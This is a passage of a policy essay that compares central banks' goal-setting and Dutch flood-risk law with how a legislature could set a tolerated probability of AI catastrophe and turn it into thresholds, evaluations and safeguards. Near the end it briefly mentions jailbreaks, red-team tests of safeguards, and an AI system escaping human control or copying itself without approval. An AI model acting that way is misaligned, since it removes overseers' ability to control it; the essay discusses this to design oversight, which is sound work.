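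> 5. **Doubt.†** The regulator must compare the limit with the highest credible estimate of the risk, even if a lower estimate is more likely. If the evidence about a model is too weak for any credible estimate, the regulator must not allow the model's release.
> 6. **Means.** The regulator chooses the capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and release conditions.
> 7. **Secondary aims.** Subject to clauses 1 to 5, the regulator must avoid delaying beneficial uses of AI. Subject to that, it must choose the cheapest of equally effective safeguards. It has no other aims.
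> 8. **Review.** The legislature will review this remit by 31 December 2031 and every five years after that. It may change the remit sooner only by a public vote.
> 9. **Publication.** The government must publish this remit and any changes to it before they take effect. Each year the regulator must publish its highest credible estimate of the risk, its main assumptions and any dissenting opinions. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.

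A central bank doesn't need the contribution clause because consumer prices count towards inflation whatever made them rise. The closest parallel is New Zealand's list of exceptions, which excused missed targets that had certain causes but still counted the price rises towards inflation. An AI regulator has to consider what caused a harm before counting it. If terrorists use a chatbot to plan an attack they could have carried out anyway, with the same number of deaths, the attack falls outside this remit. The clause also sets a world without AI as the baseline for marginal risk, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival.

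Monetary remits set a target for something that statisticians measure several times a year, whereas the probability clause limits the chance of an event that may never happen. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a decade without such an event would be almost no evidence that the regulator had met it. Walsh's contract rewards or penalises a central banker for observed inflation, but a government could not judge this regulator in the same way. It would have to examine the regulator's estimates and the reasoning behind them.

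The limit also covers all AI systems together, so the regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among developers, which a central bank does not have to do with an inflation target. If 20 developers received equal shares and their risks were independent, each could create a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000.

Monetary policy involves a lot of uncertainty, but neither country's remit has a rule like the one in clause 5. Harrison and Waldron note that estimates of how far output is from its potential are highly uncertain and that economists can revise them substantially years later. The British remit leaves the committee to deal with this uncertainty. A committee that misjudges the economy can usually change interest rates at a later meeting, whereas a regulator that releases a dangerous model may have no chance to correct the mistake.

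Some of the other clauses have monetary counterparts but work differently. Inflation targets also use yearly rates, but the British committee can let inflation stay away from target for a while, and clause 4 does not give the AI regulator that freedom. The British target is also symmetric, so a committee that pushes inflation too low has missed it, whereas an AI regulator could meet its limit by blocking every new model. Clause 7 is the only protection against this, but it may be weak, because the highest credible estimate of risk could stay above the limit for years.

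A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year may be too lenient, since it allows about a 1 percent chance of at least one such event in a century. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, even the most permissive limit on accidents killing 1,000 people was one in a million a year, although those limits applied to other activities and this one covers a whole technology. The remit also applies the same limit to an event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a billion. A legislature that wanted extra protection against the largest disasters could add a second, stricter limit for them, as the Dutch did for nuclear accidents.

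## Where central banks ended up setting goals themselves

Few governments define the goal of monetary policy as precisely as Britain's does. Most central banks work under a law that mentions stable prices, and they decide for themselves what that means. The political philosopher van ’t Klooster (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that central bankers therefore have broad discretion over goals, although they often describe themselves as only choosing the means. Some banks chose their own inflation target, while others received a target but still decided how much lost output to accept to meet it.

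### Choosing the number

The treaty that governs the European Central Bank (ECB) makes price stability the bank's main objective but gives no figure. The bank's Governing Council, made up of its executive board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, has set the figure itself. In 1998 it defined price stability as inflation below 2 percent over the medium term. In 2003 it began aiming for inflation below, but close to, 2 percent. According to the Bank of Finland's *Monetary policy strategy*, this provided a safety margin against deflation. In 2021 the Council adopted a symmetric 2 percent target, which it reaffirmed in June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Central Bank updates its monetary policy strategy*.

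These definitions sound similar but differ in what counts as failure. Euro area inflation of 1.2 percent in April 2018 met the 1998 definition but was rather low for the 2003 one. Under the 2021 target, it would be as serious a miss as 2.8 percent.

The ECB gave mainly technical reasons for aiming for inflation above zero. Higher inflation normally comes with higher interest rates, which leaves more room to cut them in a recession. Some inflation also helps real wages adjust where employers cannot cut pay, and makes it easier for prices in one euro country to fall relative to another's. Economists can estimate these benefits, but somebody still has to weigh them against the harm to people whose savings or pensions do not keep up with prices. Over 20 years, prices rise by about 35 percent at 1.5 percent inflation and about 49 percent at 2 percent.

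It is debatable whether the ECB had the authority to make this choice. Van ’t Klooster points out that the treaty does not explicitly task the bank with defining price stability, while *The Implementation and Rationale of the ECB's New Inflation Target* (2022) treats the definition as a proper part of the bank's strategy. The ECB (2021) settled several questions in one review, including the price index, the level of the target, its symmetry and the meaning of the medium term.

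In the United States, Congress has told the Federal Reserve to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", without giving a number for any of them or saying what to do when they conflict. The Fed's own rate-setting committee decided in January 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation, although the official view, which Dudley presents in *BWC Backgrounder*, is that Congress establishes the goals and the Fed pursues them. The committee set no fixed number for employment.

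The Fed also has to decide how much weight to give each of its two main goals. Janet Yellen, later its chair, described a "balanced approach". In his speech *Lambda*, Carney (2017), then governor of the Bank of England, takes this to mean equal weights on inflation and unemployment. The speech is about λ, the weight on output relative to inflation, and it cites studies that tried to infer the Fed's λ from its past decisions. Two studies of similar periods put it at about 0.1 and about 3. Although Americans know the Fed's inflation target, they can hardly tell how much output it would give up to reach it.

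The Bank of Japan used to choose its own inflation target. In *Comment on Goal Dependence for Central Banks*, Mishkin (2013) argued that it set the target too low and did too little to end deflation. After December 2012 the bank lost its freedom to set the goal, and under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, it pursued a 2 percent target much more aggressively. Mishkin credited the change with ending deflation and raising growth, though he was writing less than a year later. He also feared that the government had taken control of the bank's instruments and would press for loose policy once inflation passed 2 percent.

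### Choosing how fast to return to target

Even a bank that receives its target from a minister usually decides how quickly to correct a miss. Economists call this *flexible inflation targeting*.

Suppose a shock has lifted inflation 3 points above target, where it will stay unless the bank acts. Assume for simplicity that holding output 2 percent below its potential for a year lowers inflation by 1 point that year. The economy then loses 6 percent of a year's output in removing all 3 points, whether the bank acts quickly or slowly. The last row is the sum of each year's loss under the standard loss function.

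| | Corrected in one year | Corrected in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Output shortfall in years 1, 2 and 3 | 6%, 0%, 0% | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Inflation above target in years 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 points | 2, 1, 0 points |
| Total loss | 36λ | 5 + 12λ |

The three-year course is better if λ is above 5/24 (about 0.21), and the one-year course is better if it is below. A committee that chooses between them is therefore choosing λ, at least roughly. It is also choosing who is harmed. The one-year course causes a deep recession, in which more people are likely to lose their jobs. The three-year course leaves prices permanently about 3 percent higher, which hurts people with fixed incomes.

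Carney estimated that the Bank of England had behaved as if λ were between 0.1 and 0.2 over the whole period of inflation targeting and about 0.25 after the financial crisis, though no chancellor had specified either figure. Taken literally, a λ of 0.1 to 0.2 favours the one-year course in this example, while 0.25 favours the three-year course.

Carney argued that a government cannot write down every trade-off in advance, and that the remit and the duty to explain decisions keep the committee within limits. He added that the minutes show members disagreeing mostly about how the economy works and seldom about what they want. But his own method shows how hard it is for outsiders to check this. In his model, the extra inflation a committee accepts to avoid a 1 percent loss of output is λ, the weight it puts on output, divided by κ (kappa), the effect of output on inflation. After the crisis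 this ratio was about 0.55. If κ is 0.5, as Carney assumed, λ is about 0.28, which he rounds to a quarter. If the committee believed κ was only 0.25, λ would be about 0.14. So the same decisions could come from a committee that cared a lot about output or from one that thought inflation was hard to bring down.

After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It accepted this, arguing that keeping inflation at the target would have raised unemployment by 250,000. Germany's Bundesbank made the opposite choice after reunification and kept inflation down, which led to a deep recession. Van 't Klooster regards both as political choices, and this is hard to dispute because each bank was deciding which citizens would be made worse off.

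### Asset purchases

Until 2008, central banks worked mainly by setting short-term interest rates. When those approached zero, several banks turned to *quantitative easing*, which means buying bonds and other assets to lower long-term rates. The ECB had spent €2.6 trillion this way by December 2018.

Such purchases push up the prices of financial assets, and the richest 5 percent of households own a large share of these. If asset prices rise by 10 percent, a household with €1 million invested gains €100,000 and a household with €1,000 gains €100. The ECB's programme also included company bonds, so some firms could borrow more cheaply than others. According to van ’t Klooster, the purchases favoured oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy and carmakers in Germany, and the list included a gambling company, a luxury goods group and the airline Ryanair, but no sustainable energy.

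The purchases may still have helped poorer people overall, because many of them would have lost their jobs in a deeper recession. Carney said that research by members of his committee linked policy since the crisis to better distributional outcomes, although distribution was not one of the committee's objectives. Debelle, in his 2017 retrospective, pointed out that monetary policy had always affected distribution and that unemployment affects incomes more than interest rates do. But he conceded that the legitimacy of instrument independence could suffer if the new instruments had larger distributional effects than the old ones.

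A favourable overall effect would not settle who should have made the choice. Van ’t Klooster gives the example of a government that would support lending for green investment but oppose lending that merely led to more mortgages. If the central bank can stimulate the economy only through mortgages, that government may prefer to let inflation miss its target. How much a society wants to reach a goal can therefore depend on the instrument used, and a mandate written when central banks had one instrument may no longer match what the government wants.

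Some economists would respond by giving central banks fewer tools. Cochrane's *Central Bank Independence* (2025) argues that independence must come with a limited mandate, limited tools and accountability. Garicano's *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence* (2026) uses the ECB to show that a narrow mandate is not enough. The ECB has a narrow mandate, strong independence and a treaty ban on financing governments, yet its emergency tools became permanent and it came to treat influences on prices as if they were mandates themselves. Almost anything can affect prices, including climate change, so a duty to keep them stable can justify action in many other areas.

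Adam Posen, then an external member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, proposed a different test in *When Central Banks Buy Bonds* (2010). He addressed the fear that buying government debt makes a central bank subordinate to the government, and his subtitle refers to "the power to say no". The ability to refuse is a good test of whether a bank still controls its instruments, but it does not help a voter who objects to what the bank freely decided to buy.

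### How much control should elected governments take back?

Van 't Klooster accepts that politicians can delegate some political choices. A ban on doing so would rule out independent competition authorities and stop voters from delegating monetary policy even if they wanted to. He asks whether better policy compensates for the control a government gives up. Before 2008 it plausibly did, because most people accepted the goal of stable prices, and interest rates were too blunt an instrument to favour particular groups.

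He argues that the new instruments make governments give up more, since a central bank can now direct money to particular countries and firms. The bankers' expertise also covers less of the job. In 20 developed countries between 1950 and 2000, 47 percent of central bank board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy, and members from finance preferred higher interest rates than members from government. Bankers who worry about inequality have to present their concerns as arguments about price stability. He suggests that governments could rank the goals in the mandate, take a larger part in choosing instruments, or recruit a wider range of people, but leaves the choice to them.

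Leah Downey, a political economist, is more sceptical of independence. In her book *Our Money* (2024), as summarised by New Books Network's *Leah Downey, "Our Money"*, she argues that a legislature keeps control of experts only by regularly showing that it has power over policy. A mandate that legislators wrote decades ago and never revisited would fail this test, however clear it was. She also thinks the supposed economic benefits of independence do not outweigh its democratic costs. Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, replies that every developed country has moved towards more independence, and for a reason. Downey's proposal also carries a practical risk, because a central bank whose independence is under threat may find it hard to distinguish democratic guidance from pressure to cut rates. Kohn (2026), in *Challenges to independence*, says that threats to the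 Fed's independence have reached levels not seen since 1951.

The economic benefits of central bank independence are less certain than they once seemed. Posen's doctoral research, like Debelle and Fischer's work, found that independence did not reduce the economic losses from bringing inflation down. *Goal Dependence for Central Banks* (Kuttner and Posen, 2013) examined whether governments abuse the power to set the goal. According to Mishkin, who discussed the paper, it found that inflation in emerging economies was higher and more persistent where governments had this power. He objected that the comparison ignored the shocks each country had faced, since a bank hit by larger shocks may be right to let inflation last longer. Kuttner and Posen still favoured leaving the goal to governments. Mishkin agreed, arguing that a central bank whose aims differ from the public's will not last, because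 politicians will want to replace its leaders.

González-Páramo (2024), in *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts*, is more confident about the economic case for independence. He cites recent research finding that independence significantly reduced inflation in both rich and poor countries and had no significant link to how much output varied. The effect on inflation was weaker in the late 2010s, when inflation was low almost everywhere. But he considers the political basis of independence fragile, because nobody elects central bankers.

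Defenders of the division can accept much of this and still point to the published target. Anyone can compare it with the inflation that followed, no matter how the bank arrived at it. Van ’t Klooster does so himself when he criticises the ECB for letting inflation stay below 1 percent from mid-2013 to November 2016. The failure would have been harder to show if the ECB had promised only "price stability". A published target can also steady the public's expectations. Debelle points to Britain between 2010 and 2012, when inflation stayed above target but expectations of future inflation did not rise with it. The government also left the target unchanged, although raising it would have eliminated the miss.

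This is a good answer to the claim that central banks are unaccountable, but only a partial answer to the claim that they set their own goals. Voters cannot use the target to judge whether returning to it in three years was better than returning in one, or whether asset purchases helped the right people. A bank that writes its own target can also choose one that is too easy, as Mishkin thinks the Bank of Japan did.

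### When the division worked best

Britain came closest to a clean division from 1997, when the Bank of England gained control of interest rates, until the 2008 crisis. The only goal was for consumer price inflation, which statisticians measured every month, so a miss soon became public. The Bank relied on one main instrument, whose effects economists had studied for decades. There was also wide agreement that inflation should be low, after it had averaged 9.5 percent from 1971 to 1992.

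The Bank was also lucky that most shocks before the crisis affected demand, which moves inflation and output in the same direction. When demand falls, for example, cutting interest rates helps to correct both. Committees with very different values of λ would often have made similar decisions in response, so it mattered less that nobody had specified one. The choice of λ became important when the crisis brought shocks that raised inflation while reducing output.

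Many central banks took on more responsibility for financial stability after 2008, but it lacks most of these advantages. No single statistic measures it, and Carney notes that financial cycles are longer than business cycles, so a central bank may wait many years to learn whether its policy worked. The instruments include limits on mortgage lending and extra capital requirements for banks, and some directly affect particular groups of borrowers. Debelle observes that people agree that 2008 was a failure but disagree about what success would look like. For financial stability, unlike monetary policy, he leaves open who should define the goal and whether central banks should be free to choose the means.

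## Whether catastrophic AI risk can serve as a regulatory target

A goal is an *operational target* only if an expert body can use it to guide decisions and outsiders can tell whether the body met it. Inflation targets meet the second condition because anyone can compare last month's inflation rate with the target. If a legislature limited the risk of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the illustrative remit, outsiders would have no measured risk to compare with the limit. Four tests show how far a goal falls short of being an operational target.

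| Test | Inflation | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes. Statisticians collect prices every month. | Not directly. It is the chance of an event that may never happen. |
| Does the result come soon enough to act on? | Yes. A committee can change interest rates within weeks. | No. The first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself. |
| Can outsiders trace it to the body's actions? | Partly. Energy shocks also move prices. | Hardly. Attackers, defenders and foreign developers also change it. |
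| Can the body's instruments move it? | Yes, after a delay. | Partly. Safeguards lower it, but only for models the body controls. |

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treats catastrophic AI risk as something people can only infer from indicators, such as a model's test results. The inference can fail if the indicators measure the wrong thing or if two evaluators interpret them differently. Kasirzadeh adds that several models could each stay below a danger threshold but exceed it together. It would then be impossible to attribute a resulting disaster to the approval of any one model.

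A regulator's power to correct a mistake depends on how the developer released the model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs itself, but not one whose weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, are already public.

### What years without a catastrophe can prove

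Waiting for evidence does not solve the measurement problem, because rare events reveal their probability very slowly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound on p the value at which such a quiet record would have only a 5 percent chance:

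(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the upper bound on p, the annual probability of a catastrophe, is about 10 percent after 30 years without one and about 3 percent after a century. To confirm a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year from experience alone, a regulator would need 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 years without a catastrophe. AI would also have to stay equally dangerous throughout, since the formula assumes a constant p.

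Combining the record with expert opinion helps only a little in estimating the risk. Suppose two equally credible experts put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 90.4 percent chance if the pessimist is right and a 99.9 percent chance if the optimist is. By Bayes' rule, ten such years would lower the probability that the pessimist is right only from 50 percent to 47.5 percent.

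An AI risk target must be a quantity that analysts calculate from a model of how a catastrophe could happen. The Netherlands has used such targets for its dikes for years.

### Dutch flood law

A flood in 1953 killed about 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government's advisers then recommended that defences in the country's economic centre withstand a water level that the sea would exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. Since 2017 the standards have instead been based on flood risk, according to the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2023). The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision for Flood Risk Management* sets a target that, by 2050, nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

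Engineers turn this tolerance into a limit for each dike. ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, gives the formula:

individual risk = probability of flood × mortality × (1 − share evacuated)

In a large, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes), a flood kills about 1 percent of the people present. If the tolerated risk of death is 1 in 100,000 per year and nobody leaves in time, the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001). If 90 percent leave, it may fail once in 100 years. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, mortality can reach 10 percent, which makes both limits ten times stricter. A forecast about evacuation can therefore change the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten while the tolerance stays the same.

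A second limit comes from a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of stronger dikes with the damage they would prevent. According to ENW, the analysis values each death at €6.7 million and each other victim's losses at €12,500. The stricter of the two limits normally applies. The rule on individual risk sets the standard for about a third of dike segments. The standards for six segments in the southwest also account for how many people a single flood could kill. In all, 234 segments have limits on the yearly chance of flooding, ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000. ENW describes the standards as the result of a political process, although politicians often adopted the calculated figures.

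Dutch flood-protection law has changed in a way that could suit AI. *Meer zoden aan de dijk met resultaatgerichte normering van waterveiligheid* (van Doorn-Hoekveld, Gilissen and colleagues, 2019) explains that the old Water Act listed the segment limits but mentioned the individual risk limit only in its preamble and explanatory memorandum. The newer Environment and Planning Act contains the individual risk limit itself, and a government decree contains the segment limits. Parliament thus sets the general tolerance, and the government can update the figures that follow from it. In September 2025, for example, an amendment in the Staatscourant (2025) tightened the limit on how often one storm-surge barrier may fail to close from 1 in 200 attempts to 1 in 1,500.

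Nobody can observe whether a dike meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the assessment rules help decide which dikes pass. Under the old rules, a dike had to withstand a design water level safely, and engineers often counted early damage, such as to its outer covering, as failure. Under the new rules, they estimate the probability of a flood anywhere along the segment. A longer dike is more likely to have a weak spot. If a segment has ten independent stretches, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the segment exceeds the limit even though no single stretch does. Mainly for this reason, ENW judges that the new requirements are stricter in practice for almost all segments, but equally strict or slightly looser for dunes and structures such as locks.

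The rules changed again for the 2023–2035 assessment round, which Rijkswaterstaat's *Nieuwe Omgevingsregeling primaire waterkeringen* announced. According to IPLO's *Draaiboek LBO 2*, the handbook for that round, there are fewer detailed prescriptions than in 2017, and models should support engineers' conclusions without dictating them. This probably makes better use of local knowledge, but it also gives two competent engineers more room to disagree about the same dike. The Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* provides for such changes. It makes the limits binding from 2050 but allows exceptions where compliance is disproportionately expensive or where circumstances outside a water board's control change the assessment result.

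Dutch flood limits fail the direct measurement test but do well on the other three. Each dike has a known manager, and reinforcing it lowers the risk. The law also sets an alert value for each segment, below the maximum permitted risk, so that the minister learns of a problem in time to reinforce the dike.

The flood models have better foundations than any model of AI catastrophe. Engineers have long records of water levels and understand the physics of sand and clay. When a dike survives an extreme storm, they can revise their estimate of its strength. They also don't have to account for an adversary, such as a terrorist, who looks for weak points.

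### Financial stability and Tucker's standard

British law gives the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee an objective without a numerical target, such as a maximum frequency of financial crises. The committee must help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the financial system, mainly by finding and reducing risks to the system as a whole. It may not act in ways that it believes would seriously damage the financial sector's contribution to growth in the medium or long term. The Treasury sends it recommendations at least once a year, and the committee can reject them if it explains why.

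In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed that politicians set a *standard of resilience*, meaning how severe a shock the financial system must survive while still providing services such as payments and loans. Experts can study how often large losses occur and how they spread between firms. But how much crisis a society will tolerate is a political matter, because stricter requirements make crises rarer but can make credit more expensive.

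A British rule for pension investments sets a standard that supervisors can check before a crisis. In September 2022, government bond prices fell so fast that funds which had borrowed to invest in them had to sell, which drove prices down further until the Bank of England began buying. In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded that these funds should be able to withstand a rise in bond yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points. A supervisor can check this by calculating what such a rise would do to a fund, without knowing how likely the rise is. If the fund is too weak, the supervisor can fix that by ordering it to hold more cash or borrow less.

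However, the committee chose the 2.5 points itself. On Tucker's principle, elected politicians should at least have approved the degree of resilience behind the figure. The rule also came only after the crisis, which illustrates that resilience standards generally protect only against shocks somebody has thought of.

### Experts' doubts about estimating AI risk

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts what thresholds for advanced AI should look like, who should set them and what makes them hard to apply. They invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and from leading research institutions, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

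| Statement, paraphrased | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| A company should examine a system more closely if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically block release | 0.00 |
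| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

These experts saw a high risk estimate as a good reason to investigate, but their average rating for having it automatically stop a release was zero, which can mean that most were neutral or that they were evenly split. They preferred to have thresholds set by panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), which does not fit a simple division between politicians and experts. Such panels could advise a legislature, but if they made the final decision, voters could not easily remove the people responsible.

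Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked survey respondents whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and that the survey may have implied that they are. They also ran a public consultation with 45 participants, one of whom objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, has made a similar objection. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to societal harm but considers them hard to use at present. Aviation regulators have accident data and know how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and affects society through interactions that are hard to model. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a reasonable compromise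 until better methods of estimating risk exist. This position suits its members, which mostly use capability thresholds already, but the technical objections are sound.

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, accept that AI risk is hard to estimate but recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with a margin of safety. In a test of how much a model helps people plan an attack, for example, an evaluator could compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. If the interval overlapped the limit, the evaluator would run a larger test. For models with public weights, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. Regulators would decide how severe a harm society can accept, and developers would estimate the risk of single catastrophic events.

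Even so, their recommendations show that the field is far from having a usable number. Their proposed threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes no probability. A model crosses it when it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature. Their more complete example thresholds, for misinformation and automated AI research, use x, y and z in place of actual percentages.

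### Quantitative models of AI risk

Since late 2025, researchers have built models that could eventually supply such numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method with four main steps:

1. **Scenarios.** Analysts choose specific kinds of cyberattack.
2. **Baseline.** They estimate the harm from each attack without AI.
3. **AI's contribution.** They estimate how AI changes each factor in the attack, using its scores on cybersecurity tests as indicators. Language models supply some of these estimates.
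4. **Simulation.** They connect the factors in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on earlier ones, and sample from it repeatedly to get a range of outcomes.

A risk assessment can estimate the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI. This is probably easier than estimating the absolute risk of a catastrophe, because an error in the baseline affects the harm both with and without AI. The estimate would suit a limit on marginal risk, but a doubling of harm could be tolerable or disastrous depending on the baseline.

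*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that Bayesian networks do not need a history of catastrophes, because analysts can model the conditions that would lead to one. The resulting probabilities express plausible ranges of expert judgment and are not calibrated against how often such events occur. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends updating these judgments as new test results arrive. A regulator can learn much more from such updates than from another year without a catastrophe, but only about the parts of the risk model that the tests measure, which may include an AI system's hacking skill but not how many people want to attack a power grid.

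Uncertainty about individual steps can produce a much wider range for the overall risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and analysts know the probability of each only to within a factor of 3 in either direction. Their best estimate of the overall risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the overall uncertainty is roughly a factor of 9. The highest credible estimate is then about 1 in 11,000, which just meets the limit. If the analysts have made the same mistake at every step, such as underestimating attackers, the factor is 3⁴ = 81, and the highest estimate is about 1 in 1,200, more than eight times the limit. Whether the model passes depends on how the errors are related, which the analysts may know least about.

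Asking many experts directly leaves a similar problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated that, if present trends continue, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have a 10 percent or greater probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people or cost more than $100 billion. They expected less severe harm with pragmatic countermeasures, but still put the probability of catastrophe above 10 percent for five types of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

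A 10 percent risk over five years is about 2 percent a year, or roughly 200 times the illustrative remit's limit of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is loose, because the remit covers only events with more than 1,000 deaths, and a loss of $100 billion might kill no one. The survey's figures also leave the total risk very uncertain. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 10 percent if they always struck together and about 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. A regulator could not use estimates this broad to test compliance with the limit, although they do suggest that the experts consider present risks far above any such limit.

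### Choosing a target

A legislature could follow the Dutch and put a tolerated probability of catastrophe, as estimated by a risk model, into law. This is the only approach that makes explicit how much risk the public is asked to accept, and it lets a regulator compare a biological danger with a cyber one. But in AI, the people who build the risk model would largely decide who complies, because with uncertainty of a factor of 9 or 81, two honest teams could easily reach opposite verdicts.

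A list of forbidden outcomes is easier for legislators to write and for voters to understand. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version in which developers name intolerable outcomes and test whether their model could uniquely enable the scenarios that lead to them. Schuett and colleagues reproduce a list that Western and Chinese scientists published in March 2024. Under that list, for example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Participants in the survey agreed fairly strongly (1.27) that a company should pause development when a model crosses such a line, but were neutral on risk thresholds.

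Even a ban requires a risk tolerance. No test can prove that a model will never help with a weapon, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. Words such as "substantially" leave that decision to whoever applies the list.

A legislature could set a standard of resilience, requiring the safeguards on a model with dangerous biological knowledge to withstand ten skilled people who spend six months and $1 million trying to get past them. Testers could hire such a team before release, and the developer could strengthen the safeguards if the team succeeded. This standard does better on the four tests than the other two targets because its result is observable, comes before any harm, can be attributed to a particular developer and improves with better safeguards. But a demanding standard might stop many releases. Raman and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that people could get around virtually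 all safeguards.

Choosing how strong an attack safeguards must withstand also sets a risk tolerance, even if nobody states it. Suppose only teams stronger than that can defeat the safeguards, and each team that tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 1 in 1,000 if one such team tries each year, and about 1 in 100 if ten do. Legislators who choose the attack strength without seeing such estimates could accept far more risk than they intend.

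For deliberate misuse, a resilience standard is probably the best regulatory target, provided that experts first publish the range of risk that would remain under each possible standard. It is less useful against an AI system that escapes human control, because nobody yet knows what shock to simulate. A ban on specific abilities is more practical in that case. Testers don't need to estimate the odds that a model would cause a disaster to check whether it can copy itself to another computer.

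## Turning a risk tolerance into thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

Before anyone can use a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to decide whether a developer may release a particular model, an expert body has to work out which test results are acceptable and how strong the safeguards must be. Researchers have described how it could do this, but none of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI assessed in 2025 had published the whole calculation.

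### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two uses of a risk threshold. In direct use, which is more common in other industries, a developer estimates a model's risk before release and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. In indirect use, analysts estimate risk in advance and use the estimates to choose a capability threshold and the safeguards that go with it. The developer then only has to test what the model can do.

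They recommend relying mainly on indirect use for now, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This requires a risk model, which analysts could build by learning from near misses and small-scale harms, and by varying their assumptions to see which matter most. A complete risk model is hardly possible for a general-purpose technology, so analysts would start with a few important scenarios. Direct use would remain as a check in case a capability threshold was set in the wrong place.

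A regulator can also set two risk thresholds instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For AI, crossing the lower threshold could trigger extra tests, or require the developer to notify a regulator that could veto the release.

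Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax according to its own risk estimates, because it distrusts the estimates or because the capability brings large benefits. This advice suits companies that set their own limits, but it creates a problem when a legislature has set the tolerance. Distrusting an estimate is a technical judgment, but accepting more risk because a model is useful changes the legislature's goal. A remit could let experts set aside an unreliable estimate if they explain why, but forbid them to exceed the tolerance for the sake of a model's benefits.

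### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

The framework that Campos and colleagues developed at SaferAI adds measurable targets for safeguards. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for danger, usually a model's score on a test of ability. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Analysts set thresholds for the two in pairs, so a model that reaches a given score must have safeguards of a given strength.

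In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests, must have level 3 security against theft. This is supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They concede that such a link is still difficult to establish.

Control indicators can measure how hard a model is to steal, or how many *jailbreaks* (successful attempts to get around its safeguards) occur each month. If a model could cause a catastrophe, developers would also need evidence that it won't, such as the share of its internal workings that researchers can explain. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that gave high assurance of this for large language models.

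The expert body sets a control target, and the developer is free to decide how to reach it. This repeats the division between goals and instruments one level down.

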